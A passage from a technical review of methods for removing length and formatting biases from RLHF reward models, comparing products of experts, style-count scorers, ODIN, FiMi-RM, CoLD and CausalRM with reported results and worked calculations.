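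Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca policy on the bias model alone. A policy rewarded only for length can improve its score only by writing more, but this one ended at a length of 713 on the rm-static prompts, against 721 for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Four of the five evaluators still scored it higher than either of the other PPO policies. The ordinary LLaMA evaluator, for example, gave it 2.85, against 2.56 and 2.59 for the others. Extra length can't explain those scores, so the bias model must have rewarded something else that the four evaluators also reward. The GPT-J evaluator gave it only 0.152, compared with 0.291 for ordinary PPO and 0.193 for the model before PPO. The bias model seems to have picked up a pattern shared by reward models trained on similar data, which may well be a shortcut, though not the one it was supposed to capture.

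It is reasonable to expect small networks to find surface features. Shinoda and colleagues identified the neurons in two reward models that most closely tracked length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and similar cues, and most were in the early layers. A shallow network could therefore compute these cues. But it could also compute other easy features, and in preference data these include many that annotators were right to reward.

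Researchers working on classifiers have used small partner models to handle biases that nobody has identified. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* trained a small and a large model together, gave the small one a weak loss of its own, and gained about 11 points on questions about images when the usual answers differed from those in training. Training the small model alone and then freezing it gave poor results, sometimes close to chance, probably because it had learned far more than the bias. Using a partner as large as the main model also failed.

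### Scorers that see only style counts

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by restricting the input. A bias model that receives only a handful of counts can't learn whether an answer is correct, however many parameters it has. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

b(x, y) = w₁ · length + w₂ · paragraph breaks + w₃ · exclamation marks + w₄ · bold markers,

with the weights fitted by the Bradley-Terry loss. This amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' counts. Developers can read the four weights directly, which they can't do with 560 million parameters, and can remove a feature if its weight looks wrong.

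Shinoda and colleagues give workable definitions of the counts. They measure length in characters, count blank lines between paragraphs, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text, and measure the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt. They use these features to find the neurons mentioned above, not to train a scorer. At test time, they replace the activity of those neurons with its median.

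Measurements by Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a bias model should cover more than length. They had two reward models choose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Among pairs that differed in length, FsfairX chose the longer answer as the winner 63% of the time, but GRM did so only 55% of the time. GRM favoured exclamation marks (68%) and bold text (65%) more strongly. Correcting length alone can also make another bias worse. When they subtracted a fixed penalty per character from GRM's scores and trained a policy on the resulting choices, its answers to test questions were shorter than those of a policy trained with the uncorrected scores, but they averaged 0.66 exclamation marks instead of 0.50. The same penalty on FsfairX did not change the number of exclamation marks, so the side effect depends on the reward model.

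The style terms in the Chatbot Arena regression form a scorer much like this one. The clearest estimates come from *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which fitted the same kind of regression to votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. An answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 19.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 9.1% for headers and 6.6% for lists. The effects were larger when each feature was taken alone (27.0%, 22.3% and 16.8%) because the features overlap, as lists and length do in the Chatbot Arena votes.

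These effects are small once converted into margins. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three features leads by about 0.33 in log-odds, which gives it a 58% chance of winning. With that margin frozen into the product, the gradient on an untrained main model's margin has size 0.42 when the more heavily formatted answer wins and 0.58 when the plainer one does. The correction is gentler than the 0.34 and 0.66 of the length example, which suits features that sway annotators less than length does.

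A plain sum of feature effects also seems to be enough. When *What Wins a Vote?* added terms for combinations of features, such as bold text in an answer that also has headers, the main effects changed by at most one percentage point and the model did not predict votes any better. A larger network trained on the same counts would probably gain little, at least on votes like these.

*MedArena* (2026), which collected clinicians' votes on medical answers, counted every "#" as a header and every hyphen or asterisk followed by a space as a list item. Like the Chatbot Arena regression, it divided the difference between the two answers' counts by their sum, which gives a value for the pair and not for each response. This is harmless for a frozen bias model, because the loss needs only a margin that changes sign when the two responses swap places. Developers who prefer a score per response can use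 logarithms of the counts instead. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, half the difference of the logarithms is 0.35, close to the 0.33 from dividing by the sum. Counts that may be zero need 1 added first.

Limited input doesn't guarantee a weak model, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models respect the wishes of individual users, checked whether style alone could separate its chosen from its rejected responses. One classifier saw only how often a response used each of 150 function words, such as articles and prepositions. Another saw token count, sentence length, number of sentences, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Neither exceeded 65% accuracy, which the paper treats as evidence that its benchmark tests more than style. But 65% is high for a bias model, about the same accuracy as always choosing the longer response on the OpenAssistant pairs.

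A count scorer can't judge content directly, but it can still learn differences in quality that correlate with the counts. LMSYS's warning about step-by-step explanations applies here, and Arena gives a similar one about tone, since positive-sounding answers may also be better. The problem is worse in reward-model training than on leaderboards. The French estimates adjust for the strength of each chatbot, but a bias model fitted to preference pairs alone would not, so if stronger chatbots also use more bold text, it would attribute their wins to the bold text.

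Where a preference dataset records which system wrote each response, developers could do what the leaderboards do and fit a strength for every system together with the style weights. They would then freeze only the style part as the bias model. In the earlier worked example, this would lower the length weight from 0.9 towards the 0.5 that is really bias. It wouldn't reach 0.5, because a system's better answers can also be its longer ones, but the main model would over-correct less.

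A style scorer fitted to human choices may not remove enough of a reward model's reliance on style. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that the models' predictions correlated with style more strongly than the human labels did. For both, length mattered more than markdown formatting. Part of a reward model's reliance on style therefore exceeds what its labels account for. A frozen scorer cancels the net push towards style that comes from the labels, but it would leave the excess in place if that comes from the pretrained network, which might already associate polished formatting with good text.

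### Text-only partners for image tasks

A reward model for image tasks needs the image, the question and the answer, so leaving out the image is a natural way to restrict its input. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model does without the image on three preference datasets. In VLFeedback, a language model had ranked the answers. POVID's developers had made the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. In RLHF-V, people had corrected a model's errors.

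They trained reward models on InternVL2-8B, an open model that reads images and text, once with the images and once without.

| Trained and tested on the same dataset | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

The images raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Even the models trained with images lost only 2.8 points when Li, Wen and colleagues removed the images at test time, so these models had learned to judge mostly from the text. The models transferred poorly, averaging 68.1% accuracy on the other two datasets compared with 91.4% on their own. The model trained on POVID was right on only 47.8% of the RLHF-V pairs, worse than guessing.

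Length explains only part of this. The chosen answer is the longer one in 67.8% of the RLHF-V pairs but in 31.5% of the POVID pairs, so a length scorer would have to learn opposite rules for the two datasets. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost little accuracy. In POVID, the inserted details were often irrelevant to the question, and a model could learn to score irrelevant description lower without looking at the picture. A text-only partner can capture such a pattern even if no one has identified it.

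Their debiasing method uses the text-only model to weight the training pairs and never adds its score to the main model's. Both models start from the same weights and train side by side. For each pair, let L be the main model's Bradley-Terry loss and L_t that of the text-only model. The main model's loss on the pair is multiplied by

weight = L_t / (L + L_t).

The weight is high when the text-only model does badly on a pair compared with the main model. It changes as both models learn, unlike the fixed weights discussed earlier, but no gradient flows through it. Developers discard the text-only model after training. The table compares the main model's gradient under this weighting with its gradient under a product of experts. Δb is the text-only model's margin.

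| Text-only margin Δb | Main margin Δr | Product of experts | Weight | Weighted pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (text-only model right) | −2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| −2 (text-only model wrong) | −2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

In the top row, the main model is badly wrong on a pair that can be judged from the text alone. The product restores the pull to 0.50, but the weighted loss gives only 0.05. The weighted loss on a pair, L · L_t/(L + L_t), is always smaller than L_t, so even large errors by the main model on easy pairs add almost nothing to the loss. This should rarely matter in practice, since the main model sees the same text and starts from the same weights.

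The ratio has an advantage on data where the shortcut is very strong. On POVID, a text-only model trained first and then frozen would predict almost every label with confidence, and a product would leave the main model almost nothing to learn. With the ratio, the weight stays near one half as long as the two models fit a pair equally well. Li, Wen and colleagues also express the weight in terms of information. If both losses have fallen as far as the data allow, the weight is roughly 1/(2 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. The weight then ranges from one half, when the image removes none of that uncertainty, to 1, when it removes all of it. It therefore varies by at most a factor of two, whereas in the product a frozen partner with margins of 2 and −2 produces a sevenfold difference.

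This mild correction raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain on the other datasets was 10.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter base model, 6.8 points with the 4-billion version and 6.4 points with the 2-billion version.

Li, Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models by having each pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. The corrected models did better in all nine combinations of training data and benchmark. On MM-Vet, a broad test of visual skills, the score was 43.4 without a reward model. Choosing answers with the ordinary RLHF-V reward model lowered it to 39.9, while choosing with the corrected one raised it to 44.5. But picking from a fixed set of answers puts less pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, and they didn't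 train a policy on the corrected rewards.

The text-only partner here is as large as the main model, a setup that failed in the experiments with classifiers of mixed capacity. It works here because the partner can't see the image, and a model that judges answers about a picture without seeing it is probably judging them on the wrong grounds. Even so, the text shows whether an answer is clear and addresses the question, and the weighting plays down those qualities along with the shortcuts. In ordinary text preferences, no part of the input is so clearly needed. A reward model that ignores the prompt is missing something, but a bias model without the prompt could still judge how accurate and well written a response is, and the main model would then learn less about both.

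## Forcing the split with a length target

Shen and colleagues expected a small network with noisy input to learn length, but their loss has no length term. Developers can add one, because every response has an exact token count. The term can tie the auxiliary part to that count or keep the main reward uncorrelated with it. The split of the length effect between the two parts then no longer depends only on learning rates and starting points.

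### Two heads on one network

*ODIN* puts the main model and the bias model in one network. Chen and colleagues gave the reward model's final linear layer two outputs, a quality reward r_Q = W_Q · h and a length reward r_L = W_L · h, where h is the network's representation of the prompt and response. They trained both with the added-rewards loss, −log σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L). This loss depends only on the sum of the two reward differences, so further terms are needed to determine how the reward is split between quality and length.

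For each batch of training pairs, the length term is

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. Its lowest value is −1, which it reaches when the quality reward has no linear correlation with length and the length reward is a rising straight-line function of it. Chen and colleagues compute the term twice, once over the chosen responses in the batch and once over the rejected ones, and pool the scores from all their processors to make the estimate steadier. It is still noisy. With 128 pairs in a batch, chance alone produces correlations of about ±0.09 when the true value is zero.

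An orthogonality term, |W_Q · W_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards being perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms but be useless, so Chen and colleagues also normalise the two weight vectors before computing the rewards. They gave both terms a weight of 1 and report that this needed little tuning. One reason to expect this is that moving a length effect from the quality head to the length head leaves the sum of the two rewards unchanged, so the penalty does not conflict with the ranking loss.

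The length term doesn't set the scale of the length head's scores, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. It does fix the sign of their relationship with length, because only a positive correlation lowers the loss. On data where annotators tended to prefer the shorter response, such as the pairs Li and colleagues used, the length head would have the wrong sign, and the ranking loss could only shrink its contribution.

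### Zero correlation, yet the longer answer still wins

On the OpenAssistant test pairs, the correlation between reward and length was 0.451 for an ordinary reward model and −0.03 for the quality head. Two rank correlations, which the training did not target, were also within 0.01 of zero. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, ignoring pairs of equal length.

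| Reward model (OpenAssistant test pairs) | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter | Longer response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| Quality head, no orthogonality term | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% | 74% |
| Quality head, both terms | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

Chen and colleagues take the small loss of accuracy as a sign that the quality head makes better use of content, but the results split by length support a weaker claim. The quality head still gets most pairs wrong when the annotator preferred the shorter response. It scores the longer response higher in 73% of pairs, while annotators preferred the longer one in 66%. A model that was right 69% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to length, would favour the longer response in about 56% of pairs. The quality head therefore keeps most of the ordinary model's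 excess preference for longer responses.

The correlation is likely zero because it pools responses to different prompts. For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1 and 2, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The longer answer wins both comparisons, but the correlation between score and length across all four answers is exactly zero because the second prompt's scores are lower overall.

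Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so a network can produce this pattern without increasing the loss. It only has to lower its scores on prompts that usually get long answers and keep rewarding length within each prompt. Computing the correlation separately for chosen and rejected responses doesn't help, since each group still contains mostly answers to different prompts. The policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt, where the reward for length is unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues found the same confusion between prompts and answers in a correction that developers apply after training. Chen and colleagues did not try penalizing the correlation between the reward margin and the length *difference* within each pair, with the two responses in random order. That penalty would fix this problem, because the constants cancel.

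### Policies compared at equal length

The preference within pairs weakened from 78% to 73%, and the policies seem to have benefited. Chen and colleagues trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a separate network to estimate expected reward. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's, with each pair shown in both orders. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a policy that wins 150 prompts and loses 60 scores 80.

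To allow for GPT-4's preference for long answers, Chen and colleagues plotted win score against average length for every trained policy and compared the best score each method reached at each length. At about 210 tokens and above, the policies trained on the quality head scored higher than the others with both PPO and ReMax. Vicuna's own answers averaged 220 tokens.

Chen and colleagues also let the baselines use reward clipping, which caps the score, and a length penalty, which subtracts a constant times the token count. They searched over many more settings for the baselines than for the two-head model, which favored the baselines because the best of many noisy scores tends to rise with the number of runs. The length penalty helped, but less than the two-head model did.

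Eight college students also compared answers, using 60 prompts at each of three average lengths, near 220, 238 and 265 tokens. At every length they preferred the policy trained on the quality head to the one trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty, and their preference grew with length. In one published example, the prompt asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The quality-head policy answered in 18 tokens that the sum is 8, while the length-penalty policy gave the same answer in 69 tokens and offered further help.

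Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The clearest change was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Vicuna scored 32.7, the policies trained on the ordinary reward about 33.8 and those trained on the quality head about 34.6. Chen and colleagues write that their policies did better at every length, but at 260 tokens the policies trained on the ordinary reward scored higher on two of the four benchmarks. They did not compare against the product of experts from Shen and colleagues, so we can't tell from these results whether an explicit length target works better than a small noisy partner.

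### Length effects that are not straight lines

A Pearson penalty misses prompt-wide constants and, as Li and colleagues pointed out, curved relations. Suppose response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 300 tokens, and a reward rises by one point over the first 100 tokens and then falls by 0.35 points for every further 100. Its correlation with length is exactly zero, but a policy that writes 50-token answers would gain half a point by doubling their length.

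Zhao and colleagues found roughly this shape when they fitted a curve to the scores of an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, with length as the only input. The curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places sloped slightly downward.

Their method, FiMi-RM, turns the curve into a training target. It has three stages, which together take 938 steps:

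1. For 480 steps, they train an ordinary reward model, which picks up the length bias.
2. For 240 steps, they hold the reward model fixed and train a tiny network f to predict its scores. The network has about 6,400 parameters and sees only the response's token count, encoded as 32 sine and cosine values. Its loss is −|ρ(r, f(length))|, so it learns whichever curve correlates best with the reward.
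3. For the last 218 steps they alternate. The tiny network trains for 8 steps, then the reward model trains for 8 steps on −log σ(Δr) + |ρ(r, f(length))|, and so on.

The curve that correlates best with the reward is the average reward at each length. If training could reduce that correlation to zero, the average reward would be the same at every length, which rules out the rising-and-falling reward in the example above. The alternation matters because a reward can become uncorrelated with any fixed curve and still depend on length in a different way. Each round refits the curve to try to capture the new dependence.

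FiMi-RM never adds f to the reward. The main model has to predict the annotators' choices by itself, so it doesn't learn a residual as it would in a product of experts. Removing length worsened its fit, raising its Bradley-Terry loss from 0.530 to 0.566 during the third stage.

Zhao and colleagues tested their reward models on 5,000 Anthropic pairs, in which annotators preferred the longer response 58% of the time. The baselines include their re-run of ODIN and a plain length penalty. The last column is again calculated from the others.

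| Reward model (Anthropic test pairs) | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter | Longer response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
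| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM comes much closer to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pair. A model with about 70% accuracy and mistakes unrelated to length would score the longer response higher in 53% of these pairs, and the Gemma version's rate is close to that. Training the tiny network takes up all of the second stage and half of the third, so the reward model got about 590 updates, compared with 938 for the ordinary one. Having fewer updates may explain some of the Qwen model's small loss of accuracy.

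FiMi-RM's reward model could also use the escape through prompt constants, since the correlation is again pooled across prompts. The table suggests that it didn't do so much. Starting from an ordinary reward model may have helped, but no experiment tests this.

### Choosing answers and relabelling pairs

Zhao and colleagues used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-8 sampling, the language model writes eight answers and the reward model picks one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a policy trains directly on preference pairs, and the reward model labelled the preferred response in each of 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 then compared the answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. The figures are win rates with AlpacaEval's length correction, followed by average length in tokens in brackets.

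| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 (148) | 62.9 (179) | 58.6 (254) | 57.4 (267) |
| Length penalty | 69.2 (144) | 62.7 (158) | 57.7 (227) | 57.8 (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4 (115) | 63.5 (168) | 58.9 (244) | 58.0 (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 (125) | 66.7 (123) | 62.2 (174) | 59.5 (189) |

FiMi-RM leads in all four columns, by 1.2 to 3.3 points over ODIN. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the consistency across columns is better evidence than any one gap. A run with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that ranks several answers to the same prompt, gave the largest gain. The corrected win rate rose from 58.8 with the ordinary reward to 67.4, and answers shrank from 1,285 to 999 characters. On a more varied collection of preference data, the win rate rose from 62.0 to 66.6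 although answers were only 2% shorter, so shorter answers don't explain all of FiMi-RM's gain.

The case for fitting a curve instead of a line is weaker. Zhao and colleagues also tested their method with f restricted to a straight line. The reward's correlation with a straight-line function of length has the same size as its correlation with length itself, so this version is a Pearson penalty on an ordinary reward model. It reached 71.7 in best-of-8 sampling with Qwen, against 72.6 for the full method and 71.4 for ODIN. Two other curve-fitting networks did slightly worse than the line, and polynomial regression, at 67.1, did worse than no correction at all. These differences are mostly within noise, since the paper reports 68.3 for the ordinary reward model in its main table and 69.3 in its table of variants.

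The straight-line version and ODIN both penalise linear correlation, but only ODIN has a second head to absorb the length effect. The two nearly tied in this test, so the length head gave no visible advantage.

### Reasoning steps, and an estimator that stays

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response, and developers train them on steps labelled correct or incorrect. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found length bias in these models too. They lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by repeating them or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, and the longer versions scored higher. When they checked 300 of the rewritten steps by hand, 95.3% had kept their meaning.

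Like Shen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues pair a main model with a smaller partner and disturb the partner's input. Their main model has 7 billion parameters, and the partner, which they call the bias estimator, has 500 million. Their disturbance is cruder than noise on the word vectors: it shifts each token's number in the vocabulary by up to five places, which usually swaps in an unrelated word and leaves the token count unchanged. Without the shift, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 61.5% to 59.3% in the test described below. They attribute the drop to the estimator picking up the meaning of the steps.

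What they add is a pair of opposed correlation losses. With ρ_r the correlation between the main model's score r and the step's length, and ρ_b the same for the estimator's output b, the training loss includes

0.1 · ρ_r² − 0.5 · ρ_b²,

so the main model loses its correlation with length while the estimator gains one. A squared penalty fades as the correlation approaches zero, so unlike an absolute value it tends to leave a little behind. The two models also have to predict the labels together, through the product r · σ(b). The published loss passes this product through a logistic function once more. Since r lies between 0 and 1, the formula as printed can never give a wrong step less than a 50% chance of being correct. Zheng and colleagues presumably used unbounded scores in their code.

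They don't drop the estimator after training. The final score of a step is

r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length,

which equals (r − c) · σ(b) − α · length. With their usual setting, c = 1.1, the factor r − c is always negative, so a step loses points as the estimator's output rises, and it loses more if the main model doubts it. With c = 0.7, which worked best for one of the three solvers they tested, any step that the main model rates above 0.7 *gains* points as the estimator's output rises. The correction then has opposite signs for good and bad steps, which is hard to square with subtracting a length effect.

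To test the method, each reward model picked one of 16 solutions to each problem, scoring a solution by its weakest step. Eight were original solutions by the language model named in the first column, and the other eight were lengthened copies of them. The table gives average accuracy over two sets of mathematics problems, with the average length of the chosen solutions in brackets.

| Solver | Ordinary | Length penalty only | Product of experts (Shen and colleagues) | CoLD |
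|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.9 (440) | 58.2 (398) | 59.2 (369) | 61.5 (258) |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2 (445) | 48.4 (381) | 46.3 (391) | 49.3 (308) |
| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8 (350) | 44.7 (328) | 43.9 (320) | 45.9 (276) |

The product of experts shortened the chosen solutions every time but raised accuracy for only one solver. CoLD did better on both measures for all three, though by only about one point of accuracy for the two smaller solvers. A lengthened copy is as correct as its original, so a model can cut the average length by preferring originals to copies, without judging mathematics any better. Much of the reduction probably comes from such near-ties. For Llama-3-70B, jointly training the main model and estimator cut the average length from 440 to 366 tokens, and adding the explicit term α · length cut it to 258. Because α was only 0.0001, or a hundredth of a point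 per 100 tokens, the term matters mainly when two candidates score almost equally.

Better evidence comes from ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, with no padded copies. CoLD averaged 60.9 on it, compared with 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same human labels. Mathematics also suits the method because a step's correctness doesn't depend on its length, so removing a length effect is less likely to remove something users value.

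### How much each design guarantees

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested a plain product of experts, so a comparison has to rest largely on what each loss requires. The table assumes that training fully satisfies every loss term on the training data.

| Design | Trained to predict the labels | Property of the kept reward | Bias part after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with a frozen length model | Sum of both rewards | Accounts for what the length model leaves; may still correlate with length | Dropped |
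| ODIN | Sum of both heads | No linear correlation with length | Dropped |
| FiMi-RM | Main reward alone | Same average score at every length | Dropped |
| CoLD | Product of both outputs | No linear correlation with step length | Kept and subtracted |

The correlation terms determine the split that the plain joint product leaves open, and they over-correct for length. Suppose, in the worked example with log-odds of q + 0.5ℓ, that the penalties apply to pair margins and succeed completely. ODIN's length head must then learn 0.9ℓ and its quality head q − 0.4ℓ. This is the least-squares over-correction, and it penalizes length slightly more than the q − 0.29ℓ that a frozen length model leaves. FiMi-RM's main model, which has to predict the choices without help, ends at about 0.88(q − 0.4ℓ), so it ranks every pair as ODIN's quality head does. A target of zero correlation therefore over-corrects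 whenever better answers tend to be longer.

The published results don't clearly show a reward that undervalues detail. ODIN's quality head errs towards longer answers in its own test, probably because the penalty pools prompts, and the Gemma version of FiMi-RM is close to the 53% expected of a model with no length preference. But the annotators who labelled the test pairs leaned towards longer answers, so these tests can't detect the problem.

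Even FiMi-RM's stronger property does not guarantee that reward is independent of length. Suppose short answers all score 0, while half of the long answers score 1 and the other half −1. The average score is the same at every length, so fitting a curve to length would remove nothing. But the highest scores all go to long answers, so a policy that can learn which long answers earn them will write long answers. Whether that is a fault depends on what distinguishes the high-scoring long answers from the low-scoring ones. All of these properties also hold only for responses like those in the training data, and a policy's answers move away from that data during reinforcement learning.

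### The risks of a shared network

A second output on an existing network adds almost no parameters or computation, whereas a separate bias model needs its own parameters and training. But both of ODIN's heads read the same representation, and the length head can predict length only if that representation encodes it. The length term therefore trains the shared layers to encode length in a form that the quality head could also read with a single linear layer. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues blocked the bias model's loss from changing shared parameters for a similar reason, but Chen and colleagues let every term of their loss train the whole network.

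The orthogonality term does not guarantee that the quality and length outputs are uncorrelated, because their correlation depends on how the features in h vary together as well as on the weights. If two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the quality head reads only the first while the length head reads only the second, the weight vectors are orthogonal but the outputs still have a correlation of 0.8. In a representation with thousands of dimensions, two randomly initialised weight vectors are also nearly orthogonal from the start, so the term has little to correct. Chen and colleagues report better policies with the term than without it, but in their tests on preference pairs it changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

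The length head may also remove more than length. It reads the full representation, so its output is purely length only if its correlation with length reaches 1. At a correlation of 0.9, 19% of its variance is something else, and the ranking loss trains that part to capture whatever helps predict the annotators' choices. Developers then discard it with the head. Chen and colleagues report correlations with length only for the reward they keep. FiMi-RM avoids this problem because a network that receives only the token count cannot learn anything about quality beyond what length predicts.

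### A discarded part without any preference signal

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also divide one network's representation and use only part of it, but their method, CausalRM, never adds a bias reward. It compresses the representation into a "causal" set of variables and a "non-causal" set meant to hold features such as length and flattery. The reward head takes only the causal set as input. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both sets together, which keeps either from becoming uninformative, and a penalty limits how much information each can carry.

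The non-causal set also feeds a second head, which is trained to predict the annotators' choices. Training reverses the sign of this head's gradient before it reaches the rest of the network, so the network learns to make the head's predictions worse. Unlike ODIN, FiMi-RM and CoLD, this method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. Yang and colleagues trained reward models for mathematics and for dialogue and used them in PPO. They report higher reward-model accuracy, better policies and less sensitivity to length and flattery than the baselines.

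In a product of experts, the bias part should explain as much of the annotators' choices as the shortcut can, whereas in CausalRM the non-causal part should explain none of them. Length does predict choices in the Anthropic data, which Yang and colleagues use for dialogue, so a second head that could read length from the non-causal set would beat chance. The reversed gradient therefore pushes length out of that set. Because the decoder still needs length, length has to go in the causal set, where the reward head can use it. The limit on information in the causal set pushes the other way, but only weakly, because a token count takes little information to encode and helps with prediction. If CausalRM does reduce length bias, the reversed gradient is an unlikely cause, and the information limit is a better candidate.

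## Using only the main model in reinforcement learning

Developers fit the sum r + b but train the policy on r alone. The reward model's training loss never evaluated r by itself, so we have to use the policy's objective to work out what dropping b does.

### Removing b from the optimal policy

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy for any score is proportional to π_SFT · exp(score/β). For the sum, the exponent is (r + b)/β, and for the main model alone it is r/β. Dividing one policy by the other gives

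π_r(y | x) ∝ π_(r+b)(y | x) · exp(−b(x, y)/β).

Dropping the bias model therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(−b/β), up to a constant for each prompt. That constant absorbs any part of b that is the same for all answers to a prompt, so only differences in b between answers to the same prompt affect the policy.

In the earlier worked example, the annotators' log-odds are q + 0.5ℓ, the frozen length model learns 0.79ℓ and the main model learns q − 0.29ℓ. Consider two equally good answers that the starting model writes equally often, one of them a standard deviation longer. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the sum of the two models writes the longer answer 1.6 times as often as the shorter one, and the optimal policy for the main model alone writes it 0.75 times as often. At β = 0.1, the first policy writes it 148 times as often and the second 1/18 as often. An error in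 b therefore has a larger effect on the policy when β is smaller.

Of the discarded 0.79ℓ, 0.5ℓ reflects the annotators' preference for length and 0.29ℓ reflects quality that correlates with length. If the bias model is a small network that reads the whole text, like the one Shen and colleagues used, discarding it also discards anything else it learned.

The main model alone is also badly calibrated on length. Training matched σ(Δr + Δb) to the annotators' choices, so σ(Δr) alone need not match them. Among pairs in which one answer is a standard deviation longer, the annotators choose the longer one 69% of the time, but the main model gives it an average probability of about 52%. Some of that gap is intended, but a developer who reads σ(Δr) as the probability that a person would prefer an answer, for example to decide which pairs still need human labels, will be misled.

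### A smaller score range acts like a larger β

Dropping b changes both the scale and the content of the reward. To see the effect on a whole policy, suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed in quality and length, each with variance 1 and the same correlation of 0.4. Training on a linear score then shifts the averages without changing the spread, a closed-form result that Lamparth and colleagues use in their examples. For the score q + wℓ, average quality rises by (1 + 0.4w)/β, average length rises by (0.4 + w)/β, and the KL divergence from the starting model is (1 + 0.8w + w²)/(2β²).

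| Reward given to the policy | β | Rise in quality | Rise in length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, q + 0.5ℓ | 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Main model, q − 0.29ℓ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Quality, q | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Main model, q − 0.29ℓ | 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Quality, q | 0.78 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

At β = 1, dropping the bias model seems to reduce the gain in quality by a quarter, and even a perfect reward looks worse than the biased one. Most of this difference comes from the scale of the rewards. The sum's scores have a standard deviation of 1.28 and the main model's 0.92, so the same penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point when the main model is used alone. Multiplying a reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so dropping the bias model here acts like raising β from 1 to about 1.39. In the last two rows, β is lower so that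 the policy moves as far as it did under the sum, and the main model does slightly better than the biased reward.

The scale effect can also be mistaken for debiasing. In the earlier case of two identical models trained jointly, the one that developers keep gives 0.5q + 0.25ℓ, which is half the biased reward. At the same β, the policy adds only half as much length. A developer who looked at answer length would conclude that the method had worked, when it had only had the same effect as doubling β. The shorter answers that Shen and colleagues got from PPO could be partly due to this, since a reward with less spread changes a policy less in every direction.

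The scale can grow instead if the bias model contributes far too much. With a learned-mixin weight of 5, the main model in the example became q − 3.45ℓ, whose scores have about 2.5 times the spread of the sum. At β = 1, a policy trained on those scores ends with an average quality 0.38 below the starting model's.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the corrected reward to the spread it had before the correction, or at least reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after. Many PPO implementations already divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, which removes most of the difference in scale. How to interpret a training run's results depends on whether it did this, unless the policies are compared at equal KL divergence.

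### Methods that keep the other part

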